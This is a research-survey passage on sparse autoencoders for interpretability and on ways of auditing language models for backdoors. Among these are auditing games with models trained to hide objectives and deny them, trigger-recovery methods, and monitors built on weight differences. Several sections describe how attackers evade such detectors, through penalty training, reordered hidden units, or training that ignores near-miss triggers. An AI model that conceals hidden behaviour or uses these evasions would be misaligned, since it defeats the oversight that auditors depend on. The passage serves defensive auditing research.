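An atom can reach a feature only if δ is at least h, the distance from the nearest permitted average to the feature's line. The distance is measured to the line rather than to a particular point on it because the codes set the scale. In the toy dataset, (3, 1) is at distance 1 from the horizontal axis, so δ = 1 is just enough. In the triangle capped at 0.7, the best archetype is 0.37 from the endmember itself but 0.21 from its line.

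For centred activations, δ can be much smaller than this suggests, because the average of all centroids, weighted by cluster size, is zero. An atom built from that average consists entirely of its offset, so in principle any positive δ lets it point in any direction. However, the atom would have to spread its weights over thousands of centroids.

Training may not move an atom even when the atom is free to move. It updates an offset, like a free atom, using only the residuals on activations where the atom fires. In the toy dataset, atoms at (3, 1) and (1, 3) reconstruct every activation exactly, so the residuals are zero and the offsets never change, no matter how large δ is.

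Relaxing the anchor can repair a feature that never appears alone when the features it appears with vary across the data. Suppose an atom for deception also contains some of the fiction feature. On deceptive texts without fiction, such as business letters, the atom adds a fiction component that the activation lacks. The residual therefore points away from fiction and pulls the offset in that direction. If all the deception in the data occurs in fiction, no activation produces this pull, and the atom can remain a blend even if the offset is unconstrained.

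A rare feature produces a residual that could move an atom toward it, but on too few tokens to move the atom far. Suppose an atom fires with a code of 1 on 10,000 tokens, ten of which also contain a rare feature of strength s. With the other atoms held fixed, the best atom is an average over these tokens, so the rare feature shifts it by s/1,000. A larger δ doesn't help, because the shift is already far below the bound δ sets.

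Relaxation works better if some atom fires only on the ten rare tokens. In the earlier example with a feature of length 10, clustering left a strict atom only 0.013 long, which required a code of about 780. With centred data and δ = 1, the offset can supply an atom of length 1, so a code of 10 is enough. Relaxation can thus reverse some of the shrinkage caused by clustering, but the atom still has to lower the average error to be kept.

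A feature whose trigger never occurs in the dataset produces no such residual, so relaxing the anchor does not help recover it. Javadi and Montanari's penalty would even work against moving an atom towards that feature, because leaving the hull increases the penalty without improving any reconstruction.

### What the atoms lose, and how to choose δ

Without relaxation, a researcher can trace an atom back to the clusters it averages and look at the pictures or texts in them. An offset has no such examples. If the average has length L and the offset is shorter than that, the offset can turn the atom by at most

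arcsin(δ / L)

This angle is about 6 degrees when δ is a tenth of L, and 30 degrees when δ is half of L. Once δ reaches L, the anchor hardly restricts the atom's direction, and the atom's clusters may be misleading about what it represents. The near-convex method still expresses each atom entirely as a weighted sum of data points, but an atom with some negative weights is harder to interpret than a plain average.

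The same δ can therefore be strict in one model and loose in another. The scale behind the published values is uncertain, because Brzozowski and Chung found no standardisation in the released code. If the coordinates of ConvNeXt's activations were standardised, a typical activation would have length 45, the square root of its number of entries, 2,048, and δ = 1.0 would be about 2% of that. The paper's formula also limits the squared length of the offset, while its code limits the length itself. At δ = 0.01, the formula allows an offset of length 0.1, and the code allows 0.01. Reporting δ as a share of each atom's length would avoid both problems.

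A simple way to choose δ is to raise it until the dictionary reconstructs as well as an ordinary SAE. Fel and colleagues show that a relaxed dictionary can do this on vision models while keeping a high stability score. The reference code's default, δ = 1.0, may be too small for other models. Brzozowski and Chung's anchored dictionary lost accuracy on Pythia-160m with the reference code's settings, and regained most of it when they removed the anchor.

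De Handschutter and colleagues automated a similar rule. They start with ε = 0.001 and keep doubling it while the error falls enough. In a second stage, they pull the archetypes back towards the data one at a time, each until the total error is 1% higher. This works well when every endmember is common. But an archetype for a feature that activates on only ten tokens could be pulled all the way back to the data while raising the error by far less than 1%, so the second stage would remove the freedom to move away from the data that a rare feature needs.

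Researchers could choose δ by testing how well the dictionary recovers planted features, rather than by average error. They could add known directions to real activations, some rarely and some only alongside others, and keep the smallest δ that recovers them. They could also inspect the atoms whose offsets reach the bound. Fitting the data has moved these atoms as far from their averages as δ allows, which could be a sign of a feature that only appears mixed with others, though noise or a poor starting point could have the same effect.

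### Penalising volume instead

A volume penalty doesn't tie atoms to particular data points. It lets them go anywhere but makes a spread-out dictionary costly. The version that De Handschutter and colleagues used for comparison adds this term to the squared error:

λ × log det(DDᵀ + ηI)

Here D has one atom per row, I is the identity matrix and η is a small constant. Without η, the determinant is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the atoms. Alcacer and colleagues explain why factorisation methods need a penalty like this. Non-negative codes fit the data equally well if the atoms span a wider cone than necessary, and the penalty shrinks the cone around the data.

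The volume penalty would need changes to work in an SAE. Codes have no upper limit, so training could shrink the volume just by shortening the atoms and raising the codes, unless every atom has a fixed length. Also, a box with 3,840 edges in 768 dimensions is flat, so its volume is zero whatever the atoms are. With η, the penalty still depends on how widely the atoms spread, but it no longer measures how tightly they enclose the data.

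The penalty could also be bad for rare features. With η = 0.01, collapsing a direction of squared size 1 lowers the log determinant by 4.6, while halving the squared size of a much larger direction lowers it by only 0.7. If a rare feature's atom is the only one that uses a direction, removing that direction would lower the penalty a lot and add very little error. The penalty seems better suited to a small group of related atoms, such as those for several kinds of deception, provided a researcher can first remove the contributions of all other atoms.

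## Can targeted data collection close the gap?

Relaxing the anchor gives atoms more freedom, but learning a rare feature also requires examples of it. Each added token on which the feature fires increases the training loss from leaving it out of the dictionary.

Suppose a feature fires on one in 100 million tokens. A dataset of 250 million tokens then contains about 2.5 examples of it. Adding 10,000 tokens that activate the feature makes the dataset only 0.004% larger but raises the feature's frequency about 4,000-fold, to one token in 25,000. By the frequency threshold that Anthropic found for Claude 3 Sonnet, the feature would then have an even chance of getting an atom in a dictionary with roughly 25,000 live atoms. Before the addition, an even chance would have required about 100 million live atoms. With a dictionary of 3,840 atoms, an even chance would still require more than six times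 as many examples.

The real requirement may be higher. In Antoun and colleagues' experiment, triggers appeared in about 0.02% of the SAE training data, five times the share in this example, but that was not enough to produce a good detector for the French trigger in layer 26.

### Chat text and the refusal direction

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) tested how the dataset affects a feature they could compare with a reference, the refusal direction. This direction is the difference between a chat model's average activation at the end of harmful instructions and at the end of harmless ones. Removing it from the activations makes the model refuse less.

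One experiment compared two SAEs trained on a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Each had 32,768 atoms and was trained on 400 million tokens, one from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and the other from conversations with chatbots. A single atom from the chat SAE reconstructed the refusal direction at least as well as 32 atoms from the Pile SAE. Removing that atom's direction suppressed refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself. The closest atom in the Pile SAE seemed to represent harm in general and often fired on words like "bomb".

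The usual scores, measured only on general text, would not have revealed the problem. On the Pile, the dictionary that missed refusal explained 81% of the variance, while the chat dictionary explained 74%. The training text mattered more than which model the activations came from. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat text had an atom closer to the refusal direction than any in the SAE trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile, even though the base model had no chat training.

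Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE per dataset. Paulo and Belrose showed that changing only the random seed can change most of an SAE's dictionary, so a small difference between the two SAEs could have come from the seed. A ratio of more than 32 to 1 seems too large to have come from the seed alone.

The reference is less clear-cut than it looked in 2024. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds several refusal directions that differ geometrically. It reports that steering with any of them makes the model refuse more, and that they differ mainly in how the model refuses, for example by citing a policy or asking for more context. An atom that controls refusal may therefore be only one of several refusal features.

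### Adding text on one subject

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a similar gap in a much larger dictionary, a 34-million-atom SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet that had few features specific to biological weapons. The most relevant ones concerned materials for dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and drugs. After the researchers mixed synthetic text about biological weapons into the SAE's training data, the atom that best predicted harmful prompts fired on discussions of modifying pathogens. Anthropic gave examples of the new features but did not report how many there were.

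In a follow-up, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues used such dictionaries to detect harmful biology prompts. Oversampling biology improved the detectors on every test set except the one written by humans. On prompts translated into other languages and encodings, a detector built on a dictionary trained with 90% biology text had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for a detector built on raw activations.

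The exception may point to a risk of using synthetic data. In the synthetic prompts, requests for academic formatting usually came with harmless questions, so the detectors learned to associate such requests with harmlessness. When Bricken and colleagues added them to 300 harmful prompts, in three versions each, the detectors classified almost all of the results as harmless. A dictionary trained on synthetic text could similarly use some of its atoms to represent patterns specific to the model that wrote the text.

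### Retrieval and a worst-case loss

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, avoided synthetic text by searching an existing corpus. Their specialised SAEs start from a small seed set. For physics, the seed was 9,200 tokens from physics papers, which they expanded to 13.9 million tokens of web text before finetuning a general SAE on the result. They compared ways to do the search:

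- Keyword search worked reasonably well on physics papers but poorly on physics questions in another format.
- Dense retrieval, which compares texts by learned summaries of their meaning, did better on both.
- Reranking the results by how strongly each text's training gradient agreed with the seed's added a small further gain.

Training repeatedly on the seed itself helped on similar papers and hurt on the other format, probably because the SAE learned the template.

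Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss. If L₁ to L_N are the losses on N tokens in a batch, the tilted loss is

(1/t) × log[(e^(tL₁) + e^(tL₂) + … + e^(tL_N)) / N]

As t approaches zero, the tilted loss becomes the ordinary average, and as t grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Suppose 999 tokens have a loss of 1 and one token has a loss of 10. The average is 1.009, and the high-loss token gets a thousandth of the weight in the gradient. With t = 1, the tilted loss is about 3.2 and that token gets 89% of the weight.

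In a toy model, the tilted loss reduced the largest error and the error on rare words, but slightly raised the average error. On physics text, dictionaries represented more of the rare words as t increased. But like the worst-residual methods in unmixing, a tilted loss gives extra weight to noise. It also can't replace data collection, because a feature that fires once in 100 million tokens appears in only about one in 24,000 batches of 4,096 tokens.

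The best-known results from this work come from removing gender information from a classifier that tells professors from nurses. Muhamed and colleagues used five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens and finetuned general SAEs on them with the ordinary loss. They then removed the atoms that carried gender information. Accuracy for the worst-served group was 88.5% with the finetuned SAEs and 76.0% with the general ones. After they retrained the classifier, it was 89.5% and 89.0%, so most of the advantage disappeared. Gender is also a common feature, so the test provides little evidence about features that fire a few times in a hundred million tokens.

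### A second dictionary for what the first one missed

Finetuning an SAE can erase features it already represents. To avoid this, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, froze the general SAE and trained a second one, with 1,024 atoms, to predict the first one's reconstruction error on a chosen subject. They add the two outputs at inference. The table shows the explained variance for SAEs on Qwen 2.5 7B.

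| Text | General SAE | With second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 |

The second SAE changed the scores on general text by less than 1%. Full finetuning on UN debates reached a score of 0.850 on the debates but lowered the score on general text from 0.719 to 0.515.

Much of the gain seems to come from the new data and the extra atoms rather than from using the residual as the target. When Koriagin and colleagues added 1,024 random atoms to the first SAE and trained only those, the result on UN debates was also 0.774, with slightly more atoms active. However, they used a billion tokens per subject and measured reconstruction, which can improve a great deal without the SAE learning an atom for any very rare feature. For medicine, *Resurrecting the Salmon* reports that specialised SAEs also had more specific and more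 interpretable atoms than general SAEs of the same size.

### When more examples stop helping

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a case where better data solved only part of the problem. They tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, including prompts with kinds of jailbreak that the detector had not seen. A linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, with an AUROC above 0.999, but detectors based on a single SAE atom were much worse. Finetuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of this gap.

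Smith and colleagues got similar results whether they finetuned an existing SAE or trained a new one on chat text. Adding the probe's training prompts to the SAE's data, even many times over, had no significant effect. They also trained probes on the SAE's reconstructions. On the unfamiliar prompts, these probes scored 0.048 below probes trained on the original activations, and finetuning the SAE reduced the gap only to 0.039.

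Rarity does not explain the remaining gap well, since the SAE saw plenty of harmful prompts. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features, or that the SAE learned the relevant features badly. Absorption and hedging could cause this poor learning.

A researcher who can already label 10,000 examples of a feature should probably train a probe before trying an SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs even at tasks where SAEs had looked promising, such as spotting misleading patterns in a dataset. Training an SAE on targeted data makes more sense when the researcher can collect examples from a subject but doesn't know which features the model uses for it.

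### Breaking up a mixture

For an always-mixed feature, new examples help only if they break the old pairing. In the earlier example of absorption, with deception and fiction at right angles and each of length 1, an atom along their sum saves a penalty of λ on every deceptive passage in fiction. On a deceptive business letter, however, that atom is the best match available, and it leaves half the squared length unexplained. The true directions have the lower total loss if

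deceptive tokens outside fiction > 2λ × deceptive tokens in fiction

With λ = 0.1, it is enough to have slightly more than one token outside fiction for every five in fiction. An atom partway between deception and the sum could have an even lower loss, so a researcher should aim well above this ratio. Adding ten thousand more deceptive short stories would leave the left side at zero.

### Getting new examples into an archetypal SAE

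An archetypal SAE also needs a new table of centroids, C, because C stays fixed during training. If a researcher adds the 10,000 tokens to the training data but keeps the old C, every strict atom is still an average of centroids that barely contain the feature.

Recomputing the centroids can fix this. By the earlier estimate, k-means should give a compact group of 10,000 tokens its own centroid if the group is more than about 0.7σ from its neighbours, compared with 22σ for a group of ten. If the 32,000 centroids start at random tokens, there is now about a 72% chance that at least one starts inside the group.

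But k-means may group deceptive letters with other letters, and deceptive product reviews with other reviews. So varied examples separate deception from the features that occur with it, but also make deception less likely to get its own centroid.

It seems better to add the new points to C directly. A researcher could divide the targeted tokens into 100 groups, each mixing many contexts, and append each group's average activation to C. If the activations are centred, averaging over varied contexts cancels much of what the examples don't share. For 3,840 atoms, the extra rows add only 384,000 weights to the 123 million in W. They should go at the top of C, because the published code starts the first atoms as copies of the first rows. The targeted tokens must also stay in the training data, because otherwise keeping the new atoms would barely reduce the loss. Fel and colleagues didn't test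 a procedure like this.

### Choosing inputs without a suspect

A researcher with no particular feature in mind can look for inputs that the current dictionary reconstructs badly. Scanning new text this way takes less compute than training on it. Suppose the researcher scans 25 billion tokens and keeps the 0.01% whose residuals are largest relative to the length of their activation vectors. The feature that fires once in 100 million tokens fires about 250 times in the scanned text. If half of those firings are among the 2.5 million tokens kept, the feature fires once in every 20,000 of them, a 5,000-fold increase in frequency.

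One half is a generous assumption. Judging by Engels and colleagues' results, many of the tokens kept would be hard for any SAE to reconstruct. A residual can also contain parts of features that are already in the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found that a detector trained only on residuals was about as good as one trained on codes, and suggested that the SAE's penalty had shrunk the codes and left part of each feature in the residuals. Someone would still have to group the residuals and read the examples.

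Another approach selects outliers among the activations. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares random sampling with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. On Gemma 2 2B, with 1% of the activations kept, the outliers had norms 29% larger on average than typical activations. SAEs trained on outliers had easier-to-describe atoms in 79% of matched comparisons but reconstructed activations less well. The study didn't measure whether these SAEs learned a greater number of rare features.

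Outliers are probably a weaker guide than residuals. A feature that supplies a tenth of an activation's squared length increases the activation's squared distance from a point one activation-length away by about 10%. In the earlier example with a residual of 11%, the same feature increased the squared residual by about 60%.

Neither method can find a feature that never fires in the text being scanned. That takes new kinds of input, some of which the model itself can write. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) prompted models with only the start-of-text marker and trained SAEs on the resulting text. Compared with SAEs trained on web text, these had fewer atoms that fired frequently on random token sequences in five of seven models, but their dictionaries mostly agreed less across seeds. The generated text was also narrow in some ways. For Gemma 2B, its opening tokens covered only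 0.4% of the vocabulary. A model writing freely will also seldom produce rare content, so 100 million tokens of its own text might contain only one example of the feature.

### Auditing games

Auditors can push a model towards unusual inputs more deliberately. In an auditing game, one group hides a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the game of Marks and colleagues (2025), in which the model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward and had been trained to conceal this. The four human teams didn't know the objective, and three of them detected it. Marks and colleagues also introduced the trick of having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which is useful for data collection.

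Human teams can play such a game only once, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent and built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it, and all were then trained not to confess to it. The agent had ten guesses per run and, with ordinary chat alone, succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The best tools used a helper model to generate many varied inputs. With these tools, the agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs when the target continued raw text, 53.2% when the target wrote user messages, and 51.6% when the target continued replies that the helper had started. The same three techniques were no better than chat when the agent wrote the inputs itself, so most of the gain came from the number and variety of inputs.

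Having the model write user messages can expose an unknown trigger. In one case, the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and the agent rarely noticed this in ordinary chat. When the model wrote user messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Surprisingly, the second model reproduced the users even though it had learned the behaviour from conversations in which training scored only the assistant's replies.

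SAEs gave little benefit overall. They helped most with a model sceptical of AI regulation, where they raised the agent's success from 1 to 8 runs out of 16, but other tools reached 14 or 15. However, the SAE tool applied a ready-made dictionary to 50 generic prompts, many of which probably didn't bring out the hidden behaviour. The natural next step for targeted data collection would be to train an SAE on the inputs that the better tools found, which Sheshadri and colleagues didn't do.

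The hardest models had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on these models, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat.

### How much a researcher has to know in advance

The main objection to targeted data is that it seems circular, because a researcher must already have some idea of what to look for. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, listing dependence on seed data as a limitation.

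Knowing roughly what to look for can be enough, however. Kissane and colleagues used chat data, not a collection of refusals, and anyone who knew that the model was a chatbot could have chosen it. Anthropic's researchers chose the subject of biological weapons, but the SAE learned the more specific features without labels. A class of situations is often easy to list even if the exact trigger is unknown. The next table shows how many prompts would cover some possible triggers.

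| Trigger | Prompts to try them all |
|---|---|
| A year between 1900 and 2099 | 200 |
| The user's employer, from a list | 1,000 |
| Three words in order, from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ |
| Ten tokens in order, from a vocabulary of 128,000 | about 10⁵¹ |

The first two are trivial. At a million prompts per second, the third would take about four years and the fourth more than 10³⁷ years. A researcher who varied the dates in prompts would have activated the original sleeper agents' trigger feature without suspecting that the year 2024 was the trigger, but varying prompts will not find a long secret string.

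A search could be much faster if the model responded to part of the trigger. For a three-word trigger, the researcher could then find one word at a time, using at most 150,000 prompts. The hand-built neuron described earlier gives no partial response, so this shortcut doesn't work for it.

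## Can a feature be found without inputs that activate it?

Nobody is likely to guess a ten-token trigger, but the weights that respond to it are in the model even if nobody types it. An auditor may also suspect what the trigger makes the model do, or have a copy of the model from before someone added the trigger. The weights, the suspected behavior, or the earlier copy can each partly replace an input that activates the feature.

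### Working back from a suspected output

Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, assumed that an auditor can guess a bad output but not what sets it off. Their simplest method, SAE-Attribution, needs the suspected response, a batch of benign prompts and an SAE. For each prompt, it computes the loss L = −log P(suspected response) and the gradient of L with respect to the activation at each of the user's tokens. Averaging over tokens and prompts gives one vector g, and each atom dⱼ then gets the score

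scoreⱼ = −dⱼ · g

A high score means adding a little of the atom to the activations would make the response more likely. The atom doesn't have to fire on any of the prompts, because the score uses the atom's direction and not its code.

Qin and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt was about a certain subject. In a model that refused to discuss fruit, the two highest-scoring atoms were about fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". A second model gave its reply only if the prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports. With unrelated prompts, its top atoms were about snow or were irrelevant. Fruit atoms appeared when the researchers used prompts about snow.

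They tested a third model blind: one researcher built it, and another had to find the trigger knowing only the reply. The second researcher used a stronger method, which looks for a small set of atoms that together produce the reply:

minimise L(with s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … added to the activations) + a penalty on the size of the s's

The resulting atoms included one for astrological signs and one for divine guidance. The researcher wrote prompts that combined the candidate triggers and worked out that the actual trigger was astrology in prophetic language.

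Neither method did well in less artificial cases. Qin and colleagues trained a model on documents claiming that people with peanut allergies must avoid bananas, then started from a warning about bananas. The stronger method found vectors that made the model give the warning, but neither method found an atom for peanuts. When they started from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" with the ordinary Llama model, SAE-Attribution ranked an atom related to Mars in its top ten in only one of three layers.

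One likely reason is that many directions can cause an output without being its usual cause. Antoun and colleagues, for example, could steer Gaperon into French with atoms from SAEs trained on data without the trigger. The gradient can also vanish, as it does at the hand-built neuron described earlier, which has a slope of zero on benign prompts.

The method also needs a suitable atom in the dictionary. Ordinary text often mentions fruit, so a ready-made SAE had fruit atoms, and only the link between fruit and the reply was dormant. The dictionary may have no atom for a meaningless string or for a direction the model acquired during poisoning.

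### Comparing two models on the same inputs

An auditor with an earlier version of the model doesn't have to guess the behaviour. For Kumar's year trigger, an SAE trained on activation differences worked much better than a crosscoder. A crosscoder joins the two activations end to end and rebuilds both from a single code, so most of its atoms go to content that the models share. Kumar's explanation treats the backdoor as one added direction v:

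fine-tuned activation − base activation ≈ v (only if the trigger is present) + other changes

Subtracting one model's activations from the other's removes the content they share before the dictionary is trained. In layer 18 of the fully fine-tuned model, the difference accounted for 1.44% of the activations' variance. A direction that exists only in the difference therefore makes up about 70 times as large a share of the variance in the difference SAE's input as in the activations. A crosscoder of limited size can lower its loss more by using its atoms for ordinary content than for the difference.

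The crosscoder did better in layer 26, where the difference was about 5% of the variance and its best atom had a precision of 62% and a recall of 15%. The sparsity penalty may also partly explain the results. Kumar penalized the sum of the codes, which earlier work had found to distort crosscoders, and notes that BatchTopK crosscoders might narrow the gap. A joint dictionary can therefore obscure a backdoor, but the experiment covers only one backdoor in one small model, so it doesn't show that every crosscoder would.

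Subtraction makes a rare feature easier to learn, but it doesn't reveal an absent one, because the term v is zero on every input without the trigger. In a talk, *Your LLM Deception Monitor Is Broken* (2026), Kumar proposes running a fixed set of prompts through both models before each release and investigating further when a monitored atom fires. If none of the prompts contains the trigger, an atom that doesn't fire is no evidence of safety. Stage-wise diffing trains a dictionary on the earlier model, continues training it on the later one, and looks for atoms whose directions have changed. It has the same problem, because an atom can move towards a new feature only if that feature fires.

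Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for hidden behaviours without the exact base model or the exact trigger. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. This training teaches the public model the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one, so they then run new prompts through both models and look for the largest remaining differences.

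In eight backdoored models, triggered prompts scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above the benign average. Prompts that only resembled the trigger (near misses) scored 0.5 to 33 above it, a more useful result for an auditor, who is more likely to have near misses than the trigger itself. Near misses scored 6 to 33 in the four models from other researchers, but only 0.5 to 4 in the four that Haselhorst and colleagues had built and trained to ignore them. An attacker may be able to weaken the signal with the same training.

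They also ranked 518 groups of prompts for each model. The rankings scored 0.40 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect and chance gives 0.17 to 0.31. This test somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers had specified by hand a few groups close to the triggers.

### Reading the change in the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, get their directions without running any text through the model. They take a matrix that writes to the residual stream, subtract the base model's version from the fine-tuned one, and apply the SVD:

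ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term describes one way the fine-tuned model behaves differently. If the matrix's input contains the pattern v, the model adds an extra vector along u, with strength σ. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 u's with the largest σ from each of two matrices per layer.

A monitor for a model in use records how closely ordinary activations align with each of these directions, then flags any input that falls outside the usual range. For eight of nine kinds of backdoor, it flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations, with a false positive rate below 1%. For the ninth, it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" also occurred in the ordinary conversations.

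In a case study from the same paper, principal components of the activations separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data included 313 triggered examples, but not when it included 10. A direction derived from the weights of layer 4, without using any examples, also separated them.

However, the monitor reacts only when someone uses the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan also interpreted the directions by reading the conversations that aligned most with them. They note that this method can't reveal a backdoor if no conversation contains its trigger.

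Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translated the directions directly into words. They used a lens, which is a matrix for each layer that estimates how a change in that layer affects the last one, and then scored every word in the vocabulary. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, one of them in two ways, and made a second version of each of the six resulting models with a training penalty for favouring certain telltale words on ordinary prompts. The best method ranked a word for the hidden behaviour in its top ten for 11 of the 12 models, but in one of those 11 cases, such words ranked just as high for a control model without the backdoor.

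The table shows results for a backdoor that makes the model talk about whales. It gives the highest rank of any whale word among 72,558 words, where 1 is the top rank. The activation comparison uses Minder and colleagues' method with the same lens.

| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Penalised on ordinary prompts | Hidden units reordered | Only reading weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
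| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Outputs | 1 | over 8,000 | 1 | 1 |

The penalty hides the backdoor from the two methods that depend on traces in ordinary text. Reordering the hidden units and their connecting weights leaves the model's function unchanged but fills ΔW with noise. In the last column, the attacker trained only the matrices that read from the residual stream, while the weight method uses only the matrices that write to it. An auditor would therefore do better to run both kinds of comparison, although an attacker could presumably combine these tricks.

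The SVD can miss a small change in the weights, just as it missed a single vehicle in an image of fields. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' models, backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. If these examples were a tiny part of a large, legitimate fine-tune, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate part. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) found that, for one type of matrix, the 16 strongest directions typically held only 15% to 19% of the squared size of the weight change.

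Mixing is also a problem in the weights. Suppose fine-tuning adds two equally strong features whose directions are 60 degrees apart, each responding to a separate input pattern. Singular vectors must be at right angles, so the SVD returns the sum and difference of the two directions. The sum is 30 degrees from each feature's direction, and the difference is 60 degrees from the line along each.

Bulut's own method partly avoids this by also evaluating the whole change in the last layer. A script makes a one-page list of the tokens that the update affects most, and a language model reads it along with a description of what the update was meant to do. The method flagged 40 of 47 small models with a backdoor that redirects web requests, and 7 of 320 clean models. It flagged none of the 48 models that were given the backdoor through LoRA, which trains small added matrices.

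Running the model was at least as effective. Bulut also gave the language model a list of tokens that the update made more likely on six example tasks. With that list, it flagged 46 of the 47 full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 LoRA models. These backdoors evidently changed the models' predictions on ordinary tasks, so the result is little evidence of whether the method would detect a backdoor that doesn't.

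### Reading the trigger from the weights

The weights that read from the residual stream can point to the trigger itself. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) measures how strongly fine-tuning's change to the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are of little use because even two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave token rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tunes of the same base model.

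For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. In two families of small models, it ranked a trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. But when Khilar added the detection score to the training loss as a penalty, the method failed at every penalty strength, and the backdoor worked as well as before. The trigger still ranked first at some individual places in the weights, so a better way of combining the results from each place might recover it.

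Petrowitsch and colleagues similarly ran each token through the suspect model and measured how well its activation matched the directions that the changed weights read. This is a simple form of input synthesis, which constructs an input to activate a chosen direction as strongly as possible. A trigger word ranked first or second for three of their five backdoors. For the other two, the top words were "hate" and "whale", which belong to the hidden behaviour rather than to the trigger.

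The controls weaken this result, because the three triggers also ranked high in models trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The method finds what the model learned to read during fine-tuning, so someone still has to test whether a candidate changes the behaviour. But a list of candidates is very valuable because it greatly reduces the number of prompts to test. Trying all pairs of the top 100 words takes 10,000 prompts, compared with 2.5 billion for a vocabulary of 50,000.

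### Taking one model's weights apart

Without an earlier model, there is no weight difference to analyse. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the SVD to the fine-tuned weights themselves, detection ranged from perfect to near random depending on the model.

Parameter decomposition tries to split a single model's weights into meaningful parts. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …, and train the parts to meet three conditions:

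- The parts add up to the original weights.
- Each input needs as few parts as possible.
- The output stays nearly the same when the parts that an input doesn't need are randomly weakened.

Only the first condition is independent of data. The other two depend on what the model does with the inputs in a dataset, so an unused mechanism gets no useful training signal. Suppose no activation x in the dataset has any component along a trigger direction e. Then e · x = 0 for all of them, and

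u(v + e)ᵀx = uvᵀx

On data without the trigger, a part that responds to both v and the trigger works exactly like one that responds only to v. Training on such data doesn't favor separating the two responses, so the response to the trigger could stay hidden in a part with a familiar role.

The first condition still gives this approach an advantage over a dictionary of activations. If the parts add up exactly to the weights, the trigger's mechanism must be somewhere among them. It may end up in parts that no input in the dataset needs, which a researcher could examine separately. But those parts could also contain noise and many harmless mechanisms.

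### Reconstructing a trigger from the model's own text

A researcher can follow the gradient to an input that maximises a feature's activation, but only if the feature's direction is already known. This is easier with images, whose pixels can change gradually, than with text, which consists of separate tokens. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest in recovering planted triggers, researchers optimised text for a known bad output instead of a feature. Gradient-based methods reached a recall of only about 0.16, which according to Khilar was comparable to a baseline that sampled random sentences.

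Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to narrow the search without a known direction, a suspected behaviour or an earlier model. Their scanner exploits the fact that backdoored models often memorise their poisoned training examples:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it write under 510 different sampling settings.
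2. Find strings that recur across the outputs.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and look for signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays it little attention, and the output becomes more predictable and differs from the usual one.

Khilar reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives. It doesn't need to recover the whole trigger. In a 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. So fine-tuned backdoors can respond to part of a trigger, while the hand-built neuron does not. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the scanner may miss a trigger if an attacker has trained the model to ignore near variants of it.

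The method also depends on memorisation, but Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation in the backdoor they tested. When Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method's first step on their own models, no trigger token ranked higher than 2,950th.

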